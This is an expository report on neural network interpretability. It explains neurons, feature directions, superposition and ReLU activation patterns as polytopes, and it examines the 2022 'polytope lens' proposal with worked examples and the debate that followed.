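# Polytopes and Activation Patterns as Units of Neural Network Interpretation

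## Neurons, directions and the search for a unit of meaning

In a neural network, a polytope is a region of the input space containing all the inputs that switch the same neurons on and the same neurons off. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed groups of neighbouring polytopes as the basic units of meaning in a network. Most researchers work with two older candidates, the single neuron and the "direction", a linear combination of neurons. The proposal responds to specific problems with both, which start in the arithmetic of a single layer.

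### What a layer computes

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations that turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier, for instance, takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each of its categories. The chain consists of layers, and each layer consists of neurons. In the plainest design a neuron receives the whole list x₁, …, xₙ that the previous layer produced. It multiplies each entry by a number of its own, the weight for that entry, sums the products, and adds one further number, the bias:

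z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The result z is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies a nonlinear function to z. Without this step, stacking layers would gain nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. The networks most relevant to this report use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Many language models use smoother functions of a similar shape.

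A neuron with weights 1 and −3 and bias 0.5 has a pre-activation of 2.5 for the input (2, 0). The ReLU returns 2.5, so the neuron is on. For the input (2, 1), the pre-activation is −0.5, so the ReLU returns 0 and the neuron is off. The ReLU's output is the neuron's activation.

A layer's activation vector lists the activations of all its neurons. It is a point in the layer's activation space, which has one axis for each neuron. These spaces are large. For example, in InceptionV1, an image classifier that interpretability researchers often study, the vectors that enter the late layer inception5a have 40,768 entries.

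A training algorithm sets a network's weights and biases, adjusting them step by step until the network's errors on example data are small. Developers therefore specify how a network learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Interpreting a network mechanistically means explaining its behaviour through the internal calculations that training produced, whereas a purely behavioural study only records which outputs follow which inputs.

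*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) holds that someone understands a network's decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal such as controlling it. To gain this knowledge, researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test the hypotheses. A mistake in the first step spoils the other two. If a network stores information in combinations of neurons, for example, studying the neurons one at a time will reveal little. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and argues that wrong assumptions about the basic units doom the analysis.

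### The neuron

The neuron is the obvious first candidate for a unit of meaning because it is an explicit part of the network's architecture, and neuroscience had set a precedent. For about a century, the dominant view in that field, the neuron doctrine, held that we can understand a brain by finding out what its individual cells respond to. The doctrine led to discoveries such as cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes similar neurons in artificial image classifiers, each of which responds to curves at a particular orientation.

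A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as a curve or a dog's snout in a picture, or a mention of a famous person in a text. This definition is loose, but the field has no tighter one. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions and tentatively prefer one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, and parts of circuits among the things that papers call features. It is safer to use "feature" only for the property, and "unit" for whatever represents it inside the network.

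The ReLU gives a mathematical reason to expect features to line up with neurons, because it acts on each neuron separately. Without a ReLU, one could rotate all of a layer's activation vectors and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights. The outputs would be the same but each neuron would carry something different, so there would be no reason to expect the neuron axes to be more meaningful than other directions. With a ReLU, the layer has what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis, which encourages features to align with neurons during training but does not guarantee that they will.

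Individual neurons often don't align with single concepts. Neuron 233 of layer inception5a activates strongly for dog noses and metal poles, and Black and colleagues think it may also do so for boats. A neuron like this, which responds to several unrelated things, is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic. Researchers usually find polysemantic neurons by checking whether the images or texts that activate a neuron most fall into separate groups.

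Neurons with several meanings make a network much harder to explain. If we know that neuron 233 is on, we still can't tell whether the picture contains a dog or a pole, and the ambiguity multiplies along the connections. Olah and colleagues observe that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

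### The direction

Inception5a might still represent dog noses cleanly, but across many neurons. The second candidate for a unit of meaning is therefore a direction, which is a linear combination of the neurons in a layer or, equivalently, an arrow in activation space. A single neuron is the special case in which the arrow runs along an axis. The dot product d₁a₁ + d₂a₂ + … + dₙaₙ measures how much of a direction d an activation vector a contains. It is large when the two arrows point the same way and zero when they are at right angles.

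The best-known example of a direction with meaning comes from word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". The difference between "woman" and "man" seems to act as a direction for gender that one can add to the vectors of other words.

On this view an activation vector is a sum of arrows, one for each feature present:

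a = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and sᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. This claim, called the linear representation hypothesis, concerns only the step from features to activations, so a feature such as "dog nose" can still be a very complicated function of the pixels. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which some concepts have directions, from a strong version, in which all of them do. Much of the dispute over polytopes is about how far one can go towards the strong version.

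Elhage and colleagues give a good reason to expect networks to represent features as directions. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which is a dot product. If the neuron's weights match a feature's direction, it detects the feature in a single step, whereas a feature in some nonlinear format would take several layers to extract.

Directions can also explain polysemantic neurons: each feature has its own direction, but these directions don't line up with the neuron axes. This explanation can be enough if a layer holds no more features than it has neurons. Every feature's direction can then be at right angles to all the others, so the presence of one feature doesn't affect the measurement of the rest. But a network could usefully represent a great many properties of the world, very likely more than any layer has neurons.

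### Three features in two dimensions

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. In a small example, a layer outputs two numbers but represents three features: fur, wheels and leaves. The layer has no ReLU of its own, so the numbers can be negative. An arrow of length 1 from the origin represents each feature, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart, with fur pointing to twelve o'clock, wheels to four and leaves to eight.

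The next layer has three neurons, one to detect each feature. Each neuron uses its feature's arrow as its weights, has a bias of zero, and applies a ReLU. If each feature present has strength 1, the neurons compute the following values.

| Features present | Where the activation vector points | Pre-activations (fur, wheels, leaves) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | Twelve o'clock, length 1 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
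| Fur and wheels | Two o'clock, length 1 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| Fur, wheels and leaves | Nowhere, length 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the first row only fur is present, yet the detectors for wheels and leaves receive −½ each. This interference occurs because the arrows are not at right angles, so one feature affects the measurement of the others. The ReLU removes it by turning both negative numbers into zero, and the network recovers the three features perfectly from two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues use the network's error function to derive the general rule that negative interference adds no error as long as only one feature is active at a time.

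The second row is worse, because fur and wheels both register at half their true strength. In the third row the arrows cancel, so the picture full of fur, wheels and leaves can't be distinguished from one with none of them. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time and few occur together. Many natural features seem to be sparse. For example, most patches of most photographs contain no dog's head.

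Four feature directions in a plane can all be at least 90 degrees apart, but with five, some pair must be closer. If the five are evenly spaced, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, and a feature at strength 1 adds 0.31 to each neighbour's detector. This interference is positive, so a ReLU alone lets it through. A bias of −0.31 on each detector would bring the interference down to the threshold, but it would also lower the true signal from 1 to 0.69. High-dimensional spaces have far more room, because although only n directions can be exactly at right angles in n dimensions, the number that can be nearly so grows exponentially with n.

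The sheet of paper also shows where polysemantic neurons can come from. Its vertical coordinate rises with fur and falls with both wheels and leaves, so that number alone reflects a mixture of features. Three features can't each have their own axis when there are only two axes. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, use information theory to reach a similar conclusion, that a layer benefits from superposition when it has to encode more features than it has neurons. They also find that for some tasks an optimal code is almost always hard to decode efficiently.

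When features outnumber dimensions, rotating the axes cannot recover them all. Sparse dictionary learning instead represents each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. These directions are usually learned with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of the network under study. Sharkey and colleagues describe sparse dictionary learning as the most popular family of unsupervised decomposition methods in the field, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cautions that the resulting features are not a unique decomposition.

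Interference is still a problem. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) see its effect on the weights as a central issue in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to reasoning about the model as a whole.

### Three tests for a unit

These difficulties suggest what to ask of any candidate, polytopes included.

1. **It means the same thing wherever it occurs.** Neuron 233 fails. The test covers strength and company as well as context: a unit that stands for fur at strength 1 should not stand for something else at strength 5, or whenever a certain other unit is active.

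2. **It respects what the network computes, nonlinearity included.** An account that leaves out the ReLUs describes a different function. On the sheet of paper, the three arrows by themselves do not explain why the leaf detector stays silent in front of fur. The threshold explains it.

3. **Units can be counted and combined into descriptions shorter than the network.** A table of every possible input with its output would be perfectly accurate and no use to anyone. What helps is the property that Elhage and colleagues call decomposability: the representation splits into features, and the meaning of each does not depend on the values of the others. Twenty independent yes-or-no features take twenty explanations, and their combinations cover more than a million cases. If every combination needed an explanation of its own, there would be a million explanations to write.

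A unit can easily pass one of these tests at the expense of another. Neurons are simple to count, and each has its own threshold, but too many of them are polysemantic. Directions seem to keep a more constant meaning, and they combine by addition, which keeps descriptions very simple. They are weaker on the second test, because a direction extends through activation space without limit and contains no information about where the ReLUs in later layers will switch.

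In 2022, Black and colleagues, eleven researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, proposed a unit that takes account of neurons switching on and off. They published the proposal on 23 September on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety, nine days after *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared. Within one polytope, a ReLU network applies a single affine map (a fixed set of weighted sums plus constants). Two polytopes that share a boundary differ in the state of only one neuron, so the network should normally transform their contents in much the same way. Black and colleagues therefore took the fundamental unit of meaning to be a group of nearby polytopes that implement similar transformations. They offered this as a modification of the directions view, because the two views coincide inside any one polytope, where the network is linear, but the same direction may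 have a different meaning in another polytope. They conceded that polytopes are far harder to reason about than directions and would have to give greater predictive power to be worth using.

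## What an activation pattern is and how it defines a polytope

The activation pattern of an input to a ReLU network is a vector with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. All the inputs that share a pattern make up one polytope. Black and colleagues call the pattern a spline code, because a spline is a function made of simple pieces joined at their edges, and a ReLU network is such a function.

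The definition of an activation pattern must specify how to treat a pre-activation of exactly zero. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (Finkel, Fu and Wu, 2026) counts it as off. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (Alexandr and Montúfar, 2025) does the same, but notes that some authors record three states (negative, zero and positive). Under the two-state rule, each input has exactly one pattern, so the polytopes cover the input space without overlapping.

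### Two neurons, four patterns

A network with two inputs, two neurons and one output is enough to show how this works:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = 2h₁ − h₂

Neuron h₁ is on wherever x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, and h₂ is on wherever x₁ exceeds x₂. The lines x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₂ cross at (½, ½) and cut the plane into four wedges, one for each pattern. Within a wedge, the ReLU passes the input of each neuron that is on through unchanged and outputs zero for each neuron that is off. Where both neurons are on, the network computes y = 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − (x₁ − x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂ − 2.

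| Pattern (h₁, h₂) | Conditions on the input | Output y | An input in the wedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂ | x₁ + 3x₂ − 2 | (2, 1), where y = 3 |
| 10 | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 | (1, 2), where y = 4 |
| 01 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ > x₂ | −x₁ + x₂ | (0.2, 0.1), where y = −0.1 |
| 00 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 | (0, 0.5), where y = 0 |

The points (2, 1) and (0.2, 0.1) lie on the same ray from the origin but have different patterns. At a point (2t, t) on this ray, the pre-activations are 3t − 1 for h₁ and t for h₂. So h₂ is on for every positive t, while h₁ is on only when t is greater than ⅓. In a linear network, shrinking the input (2, 1) by a factor of ten would shrink the output from 3 to 0.3. Here the output becomes −0.1 because the smaller input goes through a different map.

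Each condition in the table keeps the points on one side of a line. If two points are on the same side of a line, so is the whole segment between them. The segment between any two points in a wedge therefore meets all of that wedge's conditions, which makes the wedge convex. The wedges also extend to infinity. Mathematicians often reserve "polytope" for bounded regions and call the general case a polyhedron, but Black and colleagues use "polytope" for both.

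### The map inside a polytope

Larger networks need a more compact notation. Let W₁ be the matrix whose rows are the weights of the first-layer neurons, and let b₁ be the vector of their biases. Switching a neuron off has the same effect as multiplying its pre-activation by 0, and leaving it on has the same effect as multiplying by 1. The ReLU can therefore give way to a mask D, a matrix with the activation pattern along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else:

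y = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) = W₂DW₁x + W₂Db₁

In the example, W₁ has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), b₁ is (−1, 0), and W₂ is the row (2, −1). If the pattern is (a₁, a₂), multiplying out gives

y = (2a₁ − a₂)x₁ + (2a₁ + a₂)x₂ − 2a₁

This formula produces all four outputs in the table. The mask depends on the input only through the activation pattern, which is the same throughout a polytope, so the coefficients are constant there and the network is affine.

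A deeper network has one mask for each layer of ReLUs. Finkel and colleagues write its matrix for a pattern A as

M_A = W_m D_{m−1} W_{m−1} … D₁ W₁

where D₁, …, D_{m−1} are the masks that A prescribes, and the last layer has no ReLU. Their networks have no biases. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, keep the biases but fold them into the weights by adding a constant entry of 1 to the input, so that a single product gives both the slopes and the constant term. They also write a convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, as one large weight matrix. The argument therefore carries over to image classifiers.

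The region stays convex in a deep network because each neuron adds one linear inequality in the input x. Once we fix the states of the first-layer neurons, the second-layer pre-activations are affine functions of x, so requiring a second-layer neuron to be on or off is a linear inequality in x. Fixing the second layer's states does the same for the third layer, and so on. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that the inputs satisfying all of these inequalities are exactly those with the given pattern. Many of the inequalities may be redundant, so a polytope can have far fewer sides than the network has neurons.

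### Crossing a boundary

Moving from wedge 11 to wedge 01 crosses the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 and switches off h₁ alone. The first layer's masked matrix, DW₁, then changes from the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) to the rows (0, 0) and (1, −1). The difference has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). Since both are multiples of a single row, it is a matrix of rank one, the simplest change that a nonzero matrix can make. In general, switching on neuron k adds

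eₖwₖᵀ

to the layer's matrix, where wₖᵀ is the row of the neuron's incoming weights and eₖ is a column with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. Switching the neuron off subtracts the same term. The layer's constant vector changes by the neuron's bias.

At the next layer, the column cₖ of the neuron's outgoing weights replaces eₖ, and the change becomes cₖwₖᵀ. For h₁ this is 2 × (1, 1) = (2, 2), which is the difference between the coefficients for patterns 11 and 01. The difference between those for 10 and 00 is the same, so the change does not depend on the state of h₂. Finkel and colleagues call equalities of this kind bending relations and prove them for networks with one hidden layer. With more layers, the change depends on the other neurons' states, but if only one neuron switches, it is still a column times a row and has rank at most one.

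The size of the change is the length of the column times the length of the row. Neighbouring polytopes therefore have similar maps if the weights into and out of the switching neuron are small, but may have very different maps if those weights are large. The output is continuous across the boundary. For example, the maps for 11 and 01 differ by 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is zero on the boundary line and grows with distance from it.

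Crossing a boundary usually switches only one neuron. But two neurons in the same layer share a boundary if the weights and bias of one are a multiple of those of the other, and crossing it then changes two entries of the pattern. If the multiple is negative, the neurons are never on together, and both are off only on the boundary. Finkel and colleagues don't count patterns that occur only on such thin sets.

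The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of positions in which they differ. It is 1 between 11 and 01. It is 2 between 10 and 01, whose wedges touch only at the corner (½, ½). When the neurons in a single layer have distinct boundaries, the Hamming distance between the patterns of two inputs normally equals the number of boundaries that a straight line between the inputs crosses, since a straight line can cross a flat boundary only once.

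Multiplying an input by a positive number can change its activation pattern only if the network has biases. Without biases, this scaling multiplies every pre-activation in the network by the same number, so no neuron switches on or off. Each first-layer condition has the form w · x > 0, so all the first-layer boundaries pass through the origin. The polytopes are cones, which means that each one contains every positive multiple of each of its points. If we removed the −1 from h₁, (2, 1) and (0.2, 0.1) would both have pattern 11.

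### Patterns over several layers

Suppose a second-layer neuron takes the output of the example and subtracts 1 before applying a ReLU:

g = ReLU(2h₁ − h₂ − 1)

This neuron switches where y = 1, but y is a different function of the inputs in each wedge. In wedge 10, the condition y = 1 becomes x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, and in wedge 11 it becomes x₁ + 3x₂ = 3. In the other two wedges y never rises above zero, so g is always off. The boundary of g therefore runs down from the upper left with slope −1 until it meets the line x₁ = x₂ at (¾, ¾), then continues with slope −⅓. It bends there because that line is the boundary of h₂, where the map that feeds g changes. It stays connected because the two maps agree on the line.

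Researchers call such a boundary a bent hyperplane. A hyperplane is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, so in the plane it is a line. A later neuron's boundary is flat in the activation space that feeds the neuron. *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) defines the bent hyperplane as the set of network inputs that the earlier layers map to that flat boundary. First-layer boundaries stay flat because there are no earlier layers to bend them.

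Adding g splits wedges 11 and 10 in two, which makes six regions with the patterns 111, 110, 101, 100, 010 and 000. The patterns 011 and 001 never occur, so not every binary vector corresponds to a polytope. *Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a second-layer neuron splits three of the four wedges and produces seven regions.

All six regions are convex because the boundary of g is straight within each wedge. But the set of inputs for which g is off, whatever the states of h₁ and h₂, is not convex. It includes (0, 1.4) and (2.9, 0), where y is 0.8 and 0.9, but not their midpoint (1.45, 0.7), where y is 1.55. A pattern that recorded only g, without the first layer, would therefore not define a polytope in the input space.

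In a network with several layers, the Hamming distance between two inputs' patterns can undercount the boundaries between the inputs. The two points above have the full patterns 100 and 110, which differ in one position, but the line between them crosses three boundaries as g switches on, h₂ switches on, and g switches off again.

An activation pattern can start at any layer of the network. Black and colleagues record the states of all M neurons in any run of layers from L to L+K as a binary vector of length M. Each resulting vector corresponds to a polytope in the input space of layer L. In InceptionV1, for example, they used all the layers from inception5a to the output to divide the space of vectors that enter inception5a. Starting at the earlier layer inception3a would include more neurons and create many more boundaries. Two inputs can therefore share a polytope for one choice of layers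 but not another, so a claim about patterns needs to specify the layers.

Black and colleagues also point out that a pattern corresponds both to a region of the layer's input space and to a pathway through the layers that follow. In the two-neuron network, x₂ can reach y through h₁, with weights 1 and 2, or through h₂, with weights −1 and −1. When both neurons are on, the coefficient of x₂ is the sum of the two products, 2 + 1 = 3. In pattern 10, h₂ is off, so the coefficient is 2. In deeper networks, each entry of M_A is also a sum of the products of the weights along each path, taken over all paths on which every neuron is on.

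Monke and colleagues turn the pathway into a decision tree. Each level of the tree tests whether one neuron is on, given the results so far. The full sequence of results is the activation pattern, and the leaf at the end holds the affine map. Each test involves all the input variables, so even a short path may not be easy for a person to interpret.

### Neurons without a sharp switch

Many language models use smooth functions in place of the ReLU, so their neurons have no exact on and off states. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, replace each 0 or 1 with a number between them, the probability that the input belongs to the region where the neuron is on. For a pre-activation z this probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and multiplying it by z gives the neuron's output, a function called the sigmoid gated linear unit. The point (2, 1) then has the soft code (0.88, 0.73) instead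 of the pattern 11, and (0.2, 0.1) has (0.33, 0.52) instead of 01. Soft codes show how far each pre-activation is from zero, which a binary pattern leaves out, but they vary continuously with the input, so no region has a single affine map. The idea also applies to GELU, the smooth function in OpenAI's language model GPT-2, which multiplies z by a slightly different probability. A simpler option is to keep only the sign of each pre-activation, as Black and colleagues did for GPT-2. The resulting binary code describes the network only approximately, because a GELU neuron with a pre-activation of −0.7 counts as off but still outputs about −0.17. GPT-2 also contains attention layers, which multiply activations by one another and so are not piecewise affine.

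### Linear regions and other polytopes

A linear region is a largest connected set of inputs on which the network's output is a single affine function. It can contain several activation regions, which is the usual name in the mathematical literature for what Black and colleagues call polytopes. If g is the only output of the three-neuron network, the output is x₁ + 3x₂ − 3 for the pattern 111, 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3 for 101, and zero for the other four patterns. The regions of those four patterns merge into one linear region, so the network has six activation regions but only three linear regions. The merged region is not convex, because it contains (0, 1.4) and (2.9, 0) but not their midpoint.

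Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, observe that much of the literature ignores this difference, and they prove that a network never has fewer activation regions than linear regions. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) sets out competing definitions of "linear region" itself. One of them does not require a region to be connected, so distant parts of the input space count as one region if they have the same map. Activation regions are the relevant object for Black and colleagues' proposal, because the network may compute the same output function in different ways for two inputs.

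*Toy Models of Superposition* also describes polytopes, but of a different kind. The feature directions in its small networks spread apart to form regular shapes, with a feature at each corner. If the directions for fur, wheels and leaves are drawn as arrows, for example, their tips form the corners of a triangle. Black and colleagues stress that these shapes lie in the network's weights, whereas their own polytopes lie in activation space. Unlike an activation pattern, the triangle would not depend on the input.

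Some work on language models uses the word "polytope" for the geometry of concepts. Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe, Yibo Jiang and Victor Veitch represent a category by the polytope whose corners are the vectors for its members. According to the summary in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), this polytope is typically a simplex, a type of shape that includes the triangle and the tetrahedron. A category with three members, "mammal", "bird" and "fish", would thus be represented by a triangle. Its edges connect the members' vectors and are unrelated to where neurons switch.

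## The argument for polytopes over directions

Black and colleagues made their case for polytope groups in continuous prose, but it has five steps:

1. A unit of meaning should keep its meaning under changes that leave it the same unit.
2. Directions fail this requirement. Multiplying an activation vector by a positive number leaves its direction alone, but it can change the directions that appear in later layers and even the class that the network predicts.
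3. Within one polytope, the network applies a single fixed map.
4. Neighbouring polytopes normally differ in the state of one neuron, so inputs with similar activation patterns go through similar maps.
5. The unit of meaning is therefore a group of nearby polytopes with similar maps.

Few people would reject outright the first step of the argument, that a unit should keep its meaning. A word that changed its meaning whenever someone said it louder would be a poor unit of language. But it is less clear how constant the meaning must be, and the case against directions depends on the answer.

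### Scaling an activation vector

On the directions view, the direction of an activation vector determines its meaning, and its length indicates something like intensity or confidence. A vector twice as long should therefore mean more of the same thing. Black and colleagues tested this expectation in InceptionV1. They scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar and ran the later layers on the result. The network then classified the picture as a cheetah. In a fully linear network, this scaling would multiply every output score by the same number, so the highest score would stay the highest.

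The class can change because a neuron's threshold stays fixed while the activations grow. Black and colleagues describe two polysemantic neurons. Neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Only car wheels activate both, so a later neuron can detect cars by turning on only when A and B are active together. Suppose this car neuron adds the two activations and subtracts 1. If a cat ear sets A to 1 and B stays at 0, the car neuron gets a pre-activation of 0 and stays off. A wheel sets both to 1, and the car neuron outputs 1. But a more prominent cat ear that sets A to 2 also makes the car neuron output 1. The two ears produce activation vectors with the same direction, but only the second turns on the car neuron.

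The cougar result is rather mild, since a cheetah is another big cat. Black and colleagues noted that the classes a picture passes through under scaling are often related, though not always, and counted this in favour of directions. Some people who heard about the experiment also thought it unfair, because nobody should expect meanings to survive so far outside the normal range of activations. Black and colleagues agreed, but objected that the directions view depends on a "distribution of validity", a range within which a direction stands for its feature, and doesn't explain where that range ends. Someone who wants to know when a model might behave unpredictably needs to know that limit.

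This reply narrows the argument. If directions only have to keep their meaning over the activations that occur in practice, the cougar example does not refute them. Polytopes would then be useful for marking where a direction stops being valid, and directions could still explain most of the network's behavior within those limits.

### Nonlinear layers and meaningful directions

A commenter on the Alignment Forum objected that the directions view had never assumed a linear network. A linear layer can only mix the directions it receives, so a network made of such layers could never form a new concept. The commenter said that researchers interpret directions in a nonlinear layer's output activations. The nonlinearities map meaningful directions in one layer to new meaningful directions in the next, and researchers hope to discover in detail how this happens.

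The commenter's example was Neel Nanda's work on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around, as on a clock where five hours after nine is two. Nanda analysed a small transformer that had learned this task. The network represents each number as an angle, using the angle's sine and cosine. To add two numbers with angles α and β, it can use the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

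No weighted sum of the four sines and cosines can produce these products, so the network needs its nonlinear parts to compute them. Yet there are readable directions for the inputs' sines and cosines before the nonlinear parts, and for the cosine of the sum after them.

The objection is right that the linear representation hypothesis places no limit on how nonlinear the computation between layers can be. So if enlarging an earlier vector changes the direction of a later one, that alone does not contradict the hypothesis. Whether any problem remains depends on what gives a vector its meaning. If the meaning comes from the inputs that normally produce the vector, the enlarged cougar vector has no settled meaning, because probably no photograph produces it. If the meaning comes from what the later layers do with the vector, enlarging it has changed its meaning from "cougar" to "cheetah". Black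 and colleagues lean towards the second answer, since they identify similar meaning with similar treatment by the rest of the network.

The commenter also pointed out that every ReLU network manipulates polytopes, including one with random weights that has learned nothing. The mathematics of the previous section therefore cannot show that polytopes are units of meaning, and the claim has to be that they make a trained network easier to understand. Black and colleagues accepted that polytopes might add little if networks mostly use linear representations. They doubted that networks do, partly because superposition needs thresholds to suppress interference, and partly because large networks far outperform equivalent linear ones. The second reason seems weak, because it shows that the computation is nonlinear, which defenders of directions already believe.

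### What stays fixed inside a polytope

Black and colleagues expected to find, within each polytope, a set of interpretable directions that are "scale invariant". Strictly speaking, this is too strong, because the map inside a polytope is affine and its constant term does not grow with the input. In wedge 11 of the two-neuron network above, the output is y = x₁ + 3x₂ − 2. Suppose the network labels an input "cat" when y is greater than 1. The input (1, 0.5) gives y = 0.5, and (2, 1) gives y = 3. Both inputs lie in wedge 11 and on the same ray from the origin, but the network labels only the second "cat".

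A ReLU network without biases is nonlinear, but multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies all its output scores by the same number, so its prediction stays the same. InceptionV1's change from cougar to cheetah under scaling therefore depends on its biases as well as its ReLUs. The change alone does not show that the vector moved into a polytope with a different meaning.

The effect of adding a direction does stay fixed within a polytope. If M is the matrix for a polytope, adding t units of a direction d changes the output by t × Md, wherever in the polytope the input starts, as long as it stays inside. Raising x₁ by a small amount t raises y by t in wedge 11 and by 2t in wedge 10, lowers y by t in wedge 01, and has no effect in wedge 00. Someone who had studied only wedge 11 would therefore get the sign wrong in wedge 01. This is a better example of a direction that is valid only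 locally than the change of class under scaling, because it does not depend on the constant term.

Raising the coordinate x₂ by t, by contrast, changes y by 3t, 2t, t or 0 in the four wedges, so its effect varies in size but is never negative. Black and colleagues explicitly allow for such directions. They say a feature can be linear across a whole layer if all or most of the pathways through the network treat it similarly. They distinguish their proposal from a "strong" version, in which even the most promising directions would cross many boundaries and might mean different things at different strengths. In their own proposal, a direction may keep its meaning everywhere but is not guaranteed to.

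### Neighbours with very different maps

The fourth step extends the argument from one polytope, where the map is constant, to the polytopes around it. Black and colleagues reason that when two polytopes share a boundary, their activations take the same pathway through the network except at one neuron. The two maps should therefore be close, and the Hamming distance between two activation patterns should reflect the expected distance between their maps. They suggest measuring the distance between maps by the Frobenius norm of the difference between their matrices (the square root of the sum of the squared entries).

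They add the condition that no neuron has unusually large weights. In the comments, Sharkey conceded that without a limit on the weights, the difference between neighbours can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the weight from h₁ to the output were 200 instead of 2. The patterns 11 and 01 would still differ in one position, but just over the boundary, at x₁ + x₂ = 1.01, h₁ would add 2 to the output, compared with 0.02 in the original network.

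The words "in expectation" matter because the Hamming distance may be a badly wrong measure of change for a particular pair of inputs. If the changes at different boundaries are unrelated and of similar size, their squares add up, so crossing k boundaries changes the map by about √k times as much as crossing one. Crossing a hundred boundaries would then produce about ten times the change of crossing one. But a single neuron with ten times the usual effect would produce the same change, and the Hamming distance would be only 1. Counting differences between patterns is reasonable if neurons have roughly equal effects, or if one averages over many pairs of inputs. The argument gives no reason to think that neurons in trained networks must have roughly equal effects, so this has to be tested empirically.

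### Normalisation in transformers

Language models are usually transformers, and a commenter raised a problem specific to them. A transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, for each word or word fragment that it processes. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back to it. Before a layer reads the vector x, a step called LayerNorm rescales it:

LayerNorm(x) = (x − mean(x)) / √(variance(x) + ε)

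The mean and variance are taken over the entries of x, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. LayerNorm also applies learned weights and constants, but one can fold these into the next layer. The vectors (2, −2, 0, 0) and (20, −20, 0, 0) both become (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0), so the next layer receives the same input in either case.

If features are directions, this rescaling does no harm, because the same feature reaches the layer at a standard length. But if a feature is a group of polytopes, rescaling could move the vector out of its group and change what it means. The network can't easily compensate, because the divisor depends on all the features present. Suppose (2, −2, 0, 0) represents fur and the model adds (0, 0, 2, −2) for wheels. LayerNorm turns the sum into (1, −1, 1, −1), so adding wheels shrinks the fur component from 1.41 to 1, although the fur hasn't changed. A meaning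 that depended on exact length would be very hard to preserve. The commenter suggested that training should therefore strongly favour meaningful directions over meaningful polytopes.

Sharkey called this reasonable and answered that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. If all the boundaries pass through the origin, he wrote, the polytopes are unbounded and amount to directions. (More precisely, the polytopes have to be cones, since the four wedges of the two-neuron network show that being unbounded is not enough.) He wrote that polytopes become relevant only for explaining what a perfectly linear model can't. LayerNorm might create a bias towards directions, but each layer would still be nonlinear, so an explanation would probably have to account for the nonlinearities. He added that the team had not thought much about LayerNorm, and that he would like to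 know whether the bias was strong enough for researchers to reason about networks without polytopes.

The objection holds for a single layer, because every positive multiple of a vector reaches the neurons as the same point, apart from the negligible effect of ε, and so has the same activation pattern.

Over several layers, however, scaling a vector can change the direction of a later layer's input, because each layer adds its output to the stream as it was before LayerNorm. Suppose the stream is (2, −2, 0, 0) and a layer adds (0, 0, 2, −2). The sum is (2, −2, 2, −2), which LayerNorm turns into (1, −1, 1, −1) for the next layer. If the original vector is ten times longer, the first layer still adds the same output, but the sum is now (20, −20, 2, −2), and the next layer's input is about (1.41, −1.41, 0.14, −0.14).

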